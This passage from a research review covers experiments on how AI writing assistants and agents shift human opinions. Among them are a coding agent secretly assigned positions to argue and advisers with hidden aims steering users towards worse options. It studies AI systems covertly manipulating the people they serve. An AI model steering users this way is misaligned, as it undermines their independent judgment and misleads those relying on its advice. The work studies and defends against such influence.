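The one-off shift is the average change from editing everyone's starting opinion once. Suppose the average opinion is 0.45, the AI pulls towards 0.7, m is 0.8 and λ is 0.3. Editing moves the average post by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The multiplier is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6, so the average opinion rises by 0.08 to 0.53, which takes the population from slightly against to slightly in favour. The shift grows because readers move towards the edited posts, write their next posts from their new positions, and have the AI edit those as well.

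The researchers also simulated a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, with Gemma editing every post by some of them. When 60% of users used it for posts on abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift, which is the highest ratio among the settings they tried and not a forecast. In the simple formula, the multiplier is always below (1 − λ)/λ, so reaching 8.9 would require λ, the weight people give their starting opinion, to be only about a tenth. The simulation used a more complicated editing curve, so that limit may not apply exactly, but the shift was still larger when people were less stubborn.

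The connections in the network are real, but the users' starting opinions and stubbornness are invented. The main simulations assume that the same people always use the same AI, that readers take an edited post as its author's real opinion, and that no news or rival AI affects users' opinions. They also leave out how seeing their own edited text might affect writers. If ordinary editing changes writers' minds as slanted autocomplete can, the simulations miss part of the AI's influence.

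### Suggestions that fit one culture better

An assistant with no political side may still default to one culture's habits. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email their boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned participants to write alone or with inline suggestions from GPT-4o, which had no instruction to favour Western examples. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

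Indians took about 53% of their text from the suggestions and Americans 42%. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average similarity in content and style between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

That increase doesn't show who moved towards whom, so the researchers also compared essays when only one group had suggestions. With suggestions, Indians' essays became more similar to unaided Americans' essays by 0.22 standard deviations, while Americans' essays became more similar to unaided Indians' essays by 0.12. This suggests a stronger pull towards American writing, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's very small p-values imply, because the tests treat thousands of pairs of essays from only 118 people as independent.

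A second measure was how accurately a program could tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 91% without suggestions to 84% with them, and from 83% to 60% for the emails, which had few obvious cultural references. Since 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian, guessing "Indian" every time would have been right 55% of the time. The suggestions removed most of what distinguished the two groups' emails, though this estimate is rough because there were so few emails.

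Essays written with suggestions also lost detail. One Indian participant writing alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another essay, written with suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but ended with family gatherings, gifts and general happiness. The effect on choice of subject was less clear. No Indian writing alone chose sushi as a favourite food, while three with suggestions did. Christmas was about equally common in both groups, at 3 of 24 essays and 5 of 36.

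### Changed texts and changed minds

The three people who wrote about sushi may have come to prefer it, or they may have accepted a convenient answer and still preferred biryani. Their essays can't show which happened, because people can express a preference in writing without holding it.

None of these studies reports whether the writers' own views changed. The UK researchers recorded opinions before the AI wrote anything but report no second rating. A writer who approved an exaggerated paragraph may have missed the exaggeration, accepted it in exchange for better prose, or shifted towards the stronger view while reading. Asking for the 0–100 rating again after the editing step would help distinguish the last possibility from the other two.

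Abdulhai and colleagues asked participants about AI and their own writing, but not about money and happiness. People who had relied heavily on the assistant said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied as people who wrote unaided. Agarwal and colleagues surveyed participants' personal values after the writing tasks, but used the results only to confirm that Indians and Americans differed. Tsirtsis and colleagues had no human participants, so they could not observe whether authors would have accepted or believed the edits.

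The UK researchers did measure changes of mind among readers, in a later experiment from the same paper. In it, 7,996 people rated their agreement with political propositions before and after reading paragraphs from the main study. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further towards the paragraph's position, on a 100-point scale, than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points for paragraphs where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and undetectable where it had changed this least.

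The AI versions may have persuaded more people partly because the originals were poorly written, so this result does not prove that exaggeration persuades people. The researchers selected the paragraphs by how much the AI had changed readers' impressions, and those changes were generally larger when the original writing was weaker. Still, an AI-assisted paragraph can change a reader's opinion even when the writer's own opinion stays the same.

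## Experiments with AI advice and with agents that take sides

Writing assistants mainly affect what people say, while other systems advise people on what to decide. Psychologists were studying such advice long before language models, after computers had taken over much of the monitoring in aircraft cockpits.

### Errors with automated aids

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Illinois and NASA's Ames Research Center distinguished two errors that people make with automated aids. A *commission error* is following a wrong prompt even though other information contradicts it, such as shutting down an engine after a fire warning when every other instrument shows it running normally. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it.

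*Automation*, a report from this research, compares how people responded to the same events with and without an aid. People with the aid missed problems that people without it would have noticed, so ordinary inattention cannot explain the omissions. But the aid modestly improved performance on all the events where it worked properly. An aid can therefore improve people's decisions on average and still cause mistakes they would not have made alone.

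Training seems to help with only one of these errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong prompts but still missed problems the aid had not flagged. This may be because a wrong prompt gives a trained person something to doubt. Two-person crews made both errors as often as people working alone, so a second person may add little protection when both rely on the same aid.

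Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of this checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. When describing their decisions afterwards, pilots also tended to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there.

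All of this research concerns situations with a right answer. An AI agent could influence choices on open questions in similar ways. The user may follow the agent's argument for one option, and may never consider the other because the agent did not mention it.

### Fifty analysts and a series of coin flips

The trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues tested this kind of influence. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and does the calculations, but the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

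The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of things like medicines or policies. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advice service for its members. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or end it, and had set a threshold of a 3–4% productivity gain. Participants had to estimate the service's effect, give an uncertainty range and make a recommendation.

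Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions this involved. Participants had to choose between two measures of productivity. They also had to decide whether to compare the farms' levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences, or the changes in productivity over time. The third decision was whether to estimate the effect for all members or only for the farms that had enrolled, and the fourth was whether to give big producers more weight or count every farm equally. Finally, they had to decide what to recommend.

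For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option. According to KIberblick, the agent was not allowed to falsify data and was supposed to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The choice of productivity measure shows how two honest arguments can lead to opposite conclusions. The options were crop yield per hectare and yield per unit of operating cost. In an invented example, a farm harvests 8 tonnes and spends $800 per hectare. After taking advice, it harvests 8.4 tonnes and spends $880. Its yield per hectare has risen by 5%, which clears the board's threshold. But its yield per dollar has fallen from 10 kilograms to about 9.5, so by that measure the advice has made the farm less productive.

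An agent favouring yield per hectare could point out that farmers have a fixed amount of land and that fertiliser prices change for reasons unrelated to the advice. An agent favouring the other measure could reply that any farm can grow more by spending more. An analyst who hears only one of these arguments has a good reason to choose that measure, but has not compared the two.

### What the analysts chose

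The agreement rate of 86%, an effect of 72 percentage points, comes from the four analytical decisions. The researchers had registered four effects to measure. The p-value in the table is the chance of a result at least this strong if the agent's lean made no difference:

| Outcome | Effect of the lean (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | 72 | below 0.001 |
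| Abandoning a side already taken | 53 | below 0.001 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |
| Final recommendation | 17 | 0.069 |

Among participants who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them. The effect was 53 points, so only about 7% switched when the agent agreed. The 53 points are directly comparable with the 72 points because, among people who have already chosen option A, a difference in switching is an equal difference in ending up with A.

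Participants who took a side first may have followed the agent less because they had already committed themselves. But they chose when to speak, and those who spoke early may have known or cared more about the question. The agent also stated its side first on 77% of decisions, so the 53-point estimate probably comes from only a few dozen decisions.

KIberblick compares the agent's influence to anchoring, in which the first number or proposal in a discussion pulls later ones towards it. This fits the order of events, but an anchor can work without any argument, while the agent also gave reasons. The trial does not show how much influence the agent would have had if it had only named an option.

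凤凰网 reports that the influence was not reliably smaller among participants with more research experience, a higher opinion of their own expertise, more education or less trust in AI. The study had only 50 participants, so these comparisons could miss all but large differences.

### Did the lean change the recommendation?

The effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. The estimated effect of 17 points, based on 50 people, is compatible with no effect and with one twice as large. The agent may have had less influence on this decision because participants already had an estimate above or below the board's threshold, so changing the recommendation would often have required persuading them to go against their own results.

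The earlier decisions had already influenced those results. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the four analytical leans to predict whether each participant would recommend extending or ending the service. The predictions were correct for 82% of participants, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common recommendation.

This is some evidence that the coin flips affected the outcome indirectly, but the exact figure is uncertain. Four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, with only about three participants in each, and a rule fitted to so few people can look accurate partly by chance. The mechanism is still plausible. If the choice of measure moves the estimate from a 5% gain to a 4.5% loss, an agent could change the recommendation by influencing the measure, without arguing about the recommendation itself.

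A manager supervising such work who reads only the final recommendation, and checks that it follows from the estimate, would find nothing wrong. KIberblick notes that a review looking only for errors would also miss the influence, because none of the choices was an error.

### Reasons and ownership

When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that anyone had assigned the agent a position. Participants who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as the others.

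The 15% figure is easy to overinterpret, because someone who has to explain why they used yield per hectare will normally give a reason without saying where they first heard it. A scientist persuaded by a colleague might do the same. Unlike the pilots, the participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately.

However, the reasons participants gave are weak evidence of how they would have decided with a different agent. For most of these decisions, a different coin flip would have led the same person to the opposite choice, probably with equally good reasons. On 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. Yet a reader would normally take a well-argued justification as evidence that the analyst had weighed the alternatives.

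That 39% is the best available indication of how often the agent replaced an analyst's judgment instead of informing it, but it is rough because people can consider an alternative silently.

### How much weight can the trial bear?

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their measures after seeing the data, so the delay weakens that safeguard. But the delay can hardly explain the main result. If all 50 participants made four analytical decisions each, 86% agreement means they followed the agent in 172 of 200. Even if the first 17 had followed it every time, the other 33 would have followed it in 104 of 132 decisions, or 79%, which is still an effect of about 58 points. The delay matters more for the uncertain results, where small choices in the analysis could move a p-value across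 the 0.05 threshold.

The setting may have made participants easier to influence. They knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and just under a third had at most two years of analysis experience. An agricultural economist might know from the start which measure a cooperative's members care about. The data were synthetic and the client was fictional, so a poor decision would not have hurt anyone.

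The agent also had instructions to take a side. An ordinary agent may have preferences but might present them less insistently or mention the alternative more often. The 72-point effect is therefore better evidence of what a persistently one-sided agent can do than of what happens in an average working session.

Because both options were defensible, following the coin did not make the analyses worse on average. It did make them less independent, so the researchers warn of a false consensus among teams that use the same model.

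The trial varied only the agent's lean, so it cannot separate the influence of the quality of the model's arguments from that of the way the agent worked. Claude Code both gives advice and carries it out. A participant who preferred the other measure may have had to interrupt the agent or ask it to redo work, which takes extra effort, as changing a default does.

### Fewer flaws with the agent

Other results favour the agent. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. A client might reasonably accept a one-sided adviser for an improvement this large.

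However, the analysts who worked without AI had chosen to do so and were not randomly assigned. They may have been less skilled, less motivated or less used to current tools. Self-selection seems unlikely to explain all of such a large difference, but the difference could easily be smaller in a randomised comparison. Anthropic also sells the agent, so independent researchers should check this result in particular.

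In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less.

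The two findings are compatible. An agent may prevent many common coding mistakes, while people who hand it the whole task may fail to notice when it solves the wrong problem. Participants in Iqbal's study also chose how much to delegate, so a lack of skill may have led some analysts both to delegate more and to produce more invalid solutions.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

People might resist an AI more if it steers them towards a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment on this question by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. The 233 participants made everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each decision had one option that the researchers designed to be best and three that were worse in recognisable ways, such as a product that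 locked the buyer into a subscription.

Participants rated the options before and after consulting one of three AI advisers. One was neutral, one had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and one had the same aim plus a set of established influence tactics. The two advisers with the hidden aim made participants' odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times as high. For example, multiplying the odds by five would raise a 20% chance to 56%. The observed shifts were up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones.

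Most people still found these advisers helpful. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% said so, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. The drop suggests that some participants noticed a problem, but a company that relied on user ratings could easily miss it.

These shifts are smaller than the 72-point shift among the analysts, but the studies differed in many ways. Sabour and colleagues' participants had rated the options before getting advice, and they had grounds for rejecting the promoted one. The researchers did not vary these factors separately, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

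### When advice replaces "I don't know"

In both experiments, people had to choose something. Outside the laboratory, they can often decline to answer, and a cautious person should do so when the evidence is poor. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, that tested whether access to AI affects whether people decline to answer.

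Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people seldom describe online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Participants could query it live in the first experiment, while later experiments mostly used prerecorded answers.

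In the first four experiments, participants with AI could ask for its answer to each question. In the last, the answer appeared automatically. In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer:

| Experiment | AI's answer | Money at stake | Declined without AI (%) | Declined with AI (%) |
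|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | No | 36 | 6 |
| 1b | On request | No | 44 | 3 |
| 2 | On request | No | 17 | 1 |
| 2 | On request | Yes | 21 | 2 |
| 3 | On request | No | 32 | 2 |
| 3 | On request | Yes | 41 | 8 |
| 4 | Automatic | No | 35 | 1 |
| 4 | Automatic | Yes | 39 | 7 |

Access to AI also made people much less accurate. In Experiment 3, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 28% of questions correctly, declined to answer 32% and got 40% wrong. People with AI answered 11% correctly, declined 2% and got 87% wrong. Of the 47-point rise in wrong answers, 30 points came from questions people would otherwise have declined and 17 from questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

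Experiment 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. People without AI reported an average of 30 when no money was at stake and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with AI reported 76 and were right 10% of the time.

### Requested advice and displayed advice

Putting the AI's answer behind a button made almost no difference here, which suggests that unsolicited advice was not the main problem. With no money at stake, AI reduced the share of declined questions by 30 percentage points when people had to request its answer and by 33 when the answer appeared automatically. With money at stake, the reductions were 33 and 32 points, respectively. The two designs were tested in separate experiments, so people were not randomly assigned between them, but the groups without AI behaved similarly in both.

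The result counts against the simple explanation that people keep their own judgment as long as the interface makes them ask for help. But most people saw most of the AI's answers even when they had to press a button, because pressing it took almost no effort and the questions were hard. In Experiment 3, they requested the AI's answer to an average of 5.3 of the six questions, or 4.5 when money was at stake.

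A button for requesting the AI's answer might matter more if people used it less, for example because they already had an idea of their own or because asking took time. Neither design required participants to answer before seeing the AI's response, which would be another way to protect their judgment. Automatic display may have slightly reduced accuracy. With no money at stake, people were right on 7% of questions when the answer appeared automatically and 11% when they had to request it, but these figures again come from separate experiments.

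### What the incentives changed

Under the payment rule, it is worth answering only if the chance of being right is more than half. If that chance is p, the expected payment in cents is

10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 20p − 10

which is positive only when p exceeds 0.5. Most people with AI would have done better to decline nearly every question. In Experiment 3, those with money at stake were right on 16% of questions and wrong on 76%, for an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents.

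The incentives made people with AI somewhat more careful. They asked for fewer AI answers, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17% in Experiment 2, from 11% to 16% in Experiment 3 and from 7% to 14% in Experiment 4. In Experiment 4 they could not avoid seeing the AI's answers, so they must have overruled them more often. They still declined far fewer questions than people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of incentives on people's willingness to decline, but it did not do so significantly in any of the three experiments that tested this. Money made people slightly more willing to decline with or without the AI, although the increase was not always significant.

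The researchers argue that because the advice was almost always wrong, following it cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was indeed unreliable, but participants did not know how often it erred. A person who has usually received correct answers from AI could reasonably put its chance of being right above 50%, which makes answering the better bet. The researchers also checked three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, and found that they were often right on five of the six questions. Following advice from one of those models might have made participants more accurate.

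The experiments are therefore better evidence that participants misjudged how much to trust the AI than that they lost the ability to suspend judgment. They also had no group that received the same wrong answers from a person or a reference book, and those sources might have reduced "I don't know" responses just as much.

Part of the effect may come from participants avoiding effort. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining to answer. The base payment was only £0.30, and some participants without AI may have skipped hard questions to save time, while those with AI could copy its answer. This does not explain the jump in confidence, though, or why people kept copying when wrong answers cost them money.

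### Biased advice and later judgments

Following one bad recommendation affects one decision. An AI could have more influence if people learned from its advice and applied what they had learned to new cases. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using the task in which people judge whether twelve faces look more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, so any tendency to choose one answer more often was measurable as a bias:

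bias = share of sets judged "more sad" − 0.5

Fifty people judged sets of faces without help and called 53% of the sets more sad. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these judgments, and it exaggerated the small human bias, calling 65% of new sets more sad. The same kind of network had almost no bias when they trained it on the correct answers.

The exaggeration came from inconsistency in the human judgments. When the researchers replaced the labels with random ones, of which 53% were "more sad", the network classified every set as more sad. Training on poor data can therefore turn a slight imbalance into a strong bias. If the pictures contain no useful information about the labels, the best strategy is to always give the more common label, which is right 53% of the time.

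A new group then worked with the biased network. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. They changed about a third of their answers when the AI disagreed and almost none when it agreed. In a supplementary experiment without any partner, people changed 4% of their answers when given the chance to reconsider. Disagreement from the AI therefore made people more likely to change their answers, and agreement made them less likely to.

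The more important measure was participants' first answer on each trial, which they gave before seeing the AI's judgment of those faces. They classified 49.9% of the sets as more sad at the start, without AI, compared with 56.3% while working with it and 61.4% by the last block of trials. By then they had moved about three-quarters of the way to the AI's own rate of 65%, so they had learned its bias even though they answered first every time.

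This learning may have been reasonable. Participants knew that the AI had been trained for the task, and they saw the faces for only half a second. Glickman and Sharot point out that adopting an adviser's bias can be rational for someone who believes the adviser is better at the task, and that people's judgments improved when the AI was accurate. Judging faces is also very different from forming an opinion on a public issue, where people can draw on reasons and commitments.

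In another version, the partners were people, and participants' bias did not grow. This may be partly because the human partners were less biased, calling only about 55% of the sets more sad. But the label also mattered, since participants' bias grew less when they believed the same biased AI was another person than when they knew it was an AI.

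## Experiments that keep the model and change the interface

Glickman and Sharot relabelled their biased AI as a person without changing the model. Changing only the presentation is the most direct way to test how much design matters, and designers of real products can change far more than a label. An assistant can give hints instead of answers, suggest a sentence or a whole paragraph, wait until the user has answered, or attach its comments to particular lines. Researchers have tested all of these, but they mostly measured whether students learned, whether people rejected wrong advice or whether writers felt in control. Any of these outcomes can improve while the assistant's lean influences users as much as before.

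### A chatbot and a tutor built on the same model

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested how practising with AI affects students' skill in mathematics. In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey took part in four mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some with a plain chatbot, and some with a chatbot set up as a tutor. The school had assigned students to these classes at random, so the groups should have been similar at the start.

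Both AI versions ran GPT-4 in the same chat window. The plain chatbot's hidden instructions contained the current problem and asked it to help the student solve it. The tutor's instructions also told it to give hints without revealing the answer, and they included solutions and common mistakes that teachers had written down. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports effects that correspond to these average scores out of 100:

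| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor raised practice scores much more and left exam scores almost unchanged, with a 95% range from about 3 points lower to 2 points higher. It seems to have prevented most of the harm, but students learned no more with it than with their books. Students who had used the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

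The tutor's instructions changed two things at once, because they limited what the model revealed and also gave it the right answers. The plain chatbot, which used GPT-4 without those answers, was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems.

To help separate the two changes, Bastani and colleagues also estimated how each version's effect varied with the plain chatbot's error rate on a problem. For a practice problem that the plain chatbot always got right, their figures imply a gain of 36 points with the chatbot and 34 with the tutor. The tutor's large advantage on practice problems therefore probably came from the teachers' solutions.

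On the matching exam problem, the figures imply a loss of 3.5 points for the chatbot group and a gain of 2.9 for the tutor group. This gap is about as large as the one in the full results, even though both versions had the right answer. That supports the researchers' conclusion that the chatbot harmed students mainly because they used it as a crutch, not because it misled them. But the estimates are rough, and the 3.5-point loss has a margin of error of about 5 points.

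The analysis also can't show which made the tutor safer, the hints or the teachers' notes on common mistakes. A cleaner experiment would give both versions the same solutions and notes and vary only whether the model may reveal the answer.

### How much the assistant supplies

Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the amount of text an assistant offered. They had 131 people each write three short argumentative essays, one alone, one with sentence suggestions and one with paragraph suggestions. In both assisted conditions, pressing the tab key brought up to five suggestions from GPT-3, with the first already selected. The conditions differed only in the maximum length of a suggestion, which was 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) for sentences and 150 for paragraphs.

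| Change compared with writing alone | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Writing speed | No clear change | About 20% faster |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 20 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Sense of ownership, from 1 to 20 | −3.7 | −5.7 |

Paragraph suggestions improved the essays, while single-sentence suggestions made them slightly worse. Dhillon and colleagues propose that single-sentence suggestions keep interrupting writers without helping them plan. Writers felt the least ownership of the essays they wrote with paragraph suggestions, but a company that tested only for quality and speed would still choose that design.

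People who did not write regularly gained about half a point in quality from paragraph suggestions, while regular writers gained only 0.07 points. Professionals had no significant gain, but there were only about seven of them.

The experiment provides little evidence about judgment, because nobody had set the assistant to favour a side. Participants rated how far the AI had influenced their opinion, and the average was 0.8 points higher on the 20-point scale with paragraphs than with sentences. That difference is small, and the autocomplete experiments found that people answer this question inaccurately.

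Dhillon and colleagues also report that writing quality improved when people moved from sentence suggestions to paragraph suggestions and dropped when they moved from paragraph suggestions to writing alone. The researchers take the drop as a possible sign of over-reliance. But in all three orders the study used, unaided writing came either first or straight after the paragraph suggestions. The drop could just be the difference between writing with paragraph suggestions and without them.

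*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* gives another reason to think that how much text the AI shows matters. Participants saw a complete answer for an analytical task and a list of bullet points for a creative one. The complete answer raised the overlap between their vocabulary and the AI's from 0.104 to 0.128, on a scale where 1 means the same set of words. The bullet points raised it only from 0.082 to 0.087, which could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that format was the clearest influence on how much people reused. However, each format was used for only one task, so people might have borrowed less in the creative task whatever the AI had shown them.

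*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, describes an earlier study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw all of it. This makes sense for a problem with steps, because a person needs to see the faulty step to find it. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a complete solution let students skip the work that the exam would test. How much of a solution to show seems to depend on whether the user is supposed to check the reasoning or practise it.

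### Leaving something for the user to ask

A chatbot might also encourage people to think by leaving its answer slightly incomplete. In *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, Yamamoto (2024) tested this with 300 people in Japan, who used chatbots built on GPT-3.5 to form opinions on debate topics such as a carbon tax, restrictions on whaling and charging for ambulances.

The plain version only answered questions. A second added short summaries of what a supporter and an opponent thought. A third mentioned that there were supporters and opponents, but users had to ask for their reasons. A fourth worked like the third but included links users could click to ask for them.

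People whose chatbot only hinted at other views asked more questions and spent longer on the task than people with the plain version or the version with summaries. They also tended to write longer opinions that covered more perspectives than those of people with the plain version. People with the summaries put in about as much effort as people with the plain version, even though the summaries gave them both sides without any extra work.

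This is encouraging because the topics had no right answer and the outcome measured was closer to judgment than to a feeling of control. But the extra perspectives may have come from the chatbot's answers to the extra questions. If the chatbot favored one side, people who asked more questions would see more slanted text. Yamamoto did not make the chatbots favor opposite sides, so the experiment can't show whether curious users are harder to steer or just better informed by the same source.

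The method also has a commercial use, because a design that makes people ask more questions keeps them using the product longer, whether or not the questions improve their decisions.

### Thinking before the advice appears

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think for themselves before they accept a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff may have to complete a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first. An AI tool can delay its advice or ask for the user's answer first.

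A researcher can isolate the effect of timing by giving everyone the same advice and changing only when it appears. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment of this kind, in which 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty while an AI system gave them wrong assessments. The experiment compared judging before seeing the AI's assessment with judging after. Since the AI makes the same mistakes in both conditions, any difference in accuracy would be an effect of the order.

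The best-known results come from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing functions with simpler designs that explained the AI's recommendation. Forcing functions significantly reduced *overreliance*, the acceptance of wrong advice, but people tended to prefer and trust the designs they performed worse with. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that people often found the most effective interventions frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

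Forcing functions helped people with a high *need for cognition*, or liking for mental effort, more than others. These people may have needed the least protection, since they are probably more likely to question advice anyway. Forcing functions could therefore widen the gap between careful and careless users, even if they help on average.

Explanations are a gentler alternative, but they can also make people more willing to accept wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This fits the earlier model of checking, in which an explanation protects people if it lowers the effort of checking (c). If it only makes the advice sound more convincing, people lower their estimate of the chance of error (q) and check less.

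Later evidence on forcing functions is mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports that three of them failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations when 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. They failed most clearly among participants with a low need for cognition. This may be because a pause gives people time but no new information, so someone who can't judge the risk of violence from a case description still has little basis for questioning the AI's recommendation.

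Even when forcing works, it can make people reject good advice as well as bad. Take an AI that is right 80% of the time, and suppose, with invented numbers, that a forced pause leads people to correct half of its wrong answers and to replace one in eight of its right answers with a wrong one. The change in accuracy is

0.2 × ½ − 0.8 × ⅛ = 0.10 − 0.10 = 0

With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same pause would lower accuracy by 9 percentage points, because users would have fewer errors to catch and more right answers to wrongly reject. A forcing function that helped with a weak model may therefore hurt accuracy with a strong one, unless people become better at telling good advice from bad. This calculation applies only to questions with right answers. A better model's opinions on open questions are not more often "correct", so the case for making people think first does not weaken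 in the same way.

Committing to an answer first doesn't guarantee independent judgment either. People adopted the face-judging AI's bias even though they always answered before it did, and the opinionated coding agent led many analysts to switch sides after they had already taken one. Neither experiment randomly assigned people to answer before or after the AI, so neither shows how much committing first helped.

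An agent might also make its own choices easier to question. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which a tool broke data-analysis tasks into subgoals and assumptions that users could edit, which helped them verify and steer the output. In the farming trial, such a tool could have listed "yield per hectare" as an assumption for the analyst to confirm. The analyst would at least have known there was a choice, though the agent could still have argued for only one option.

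Each of these tests concerns a single decision or task. In August 2026, *AI Watchdog* reported no known test of cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulation over a longer conversation with an AI. Users may stop and think the first time they are asked to, but by the twentieth message they might click through the same request without reading it.

### Comments beside the text

*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) moved an assistant's feedback from a chat window into comments attached to particular passages and kept the rest of the interface the same. Each of the 22 participants revised four average-quality student essays in Microsoft Word, two with each design. For each design, one eight-minute task focused on grammar and style and the other on argument and structure.

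In the grammar and style task, people pasted an average of 199 words at a time from the chat and 35 from the comments. They changed 22.5% of the document with the chat and 6.8% with the comments. In the structure task, they again pasted more at a time from the chat (186 words versus 69), but the share of the document they changed did not differ reliably between the two interfaces.

Some of this difference comes from the form of the output. Chat replies averaged 302 words, and one participant described pasting in the whole revised essay after reading it over. Comments averaged 29 words, so nobody could paste 199 words from one. The experiment therefore changed the size and form of the feedback as well as its position. Testing position alone would have required showing the same short comments in the chat window.

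People felt more responsible for the result with the comments than with the chat. On a five-point scale, their agreement that they were the main contributor averaged 4.0 with the comments and 2.3 with the chat, while their sense of control averaged 4.1 and 3.5. They also found the comments much more demanding. Mental demand was 81 out of 100 with the comments and 52 with the chat, and effort was 73 and 41, though frustration did not differ significantly.

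Lou and colleagues call this extra effort a "desirable difficulty", meaning that it comes from useful thinking. The interviews partly support this, since participants described having to decide whether they wanted each change. Participants also felt more in control in the condition where they pasted less of the AI's text, unlike the writers in *Reactive Writers*, who felt in control whatever happened to their text.

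The experiment did not measure whether the revisions were better or whether anyone's opinion changed. Participants edited other people's essays, so they had no view of their own to defend. Comments might make it easier to reject a slanted suggestion, because the user considers each one separately. They might equally lead the user to accept 14 small changes that each look reasonable but together slant the essay.

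### Making sources and borrowing visible

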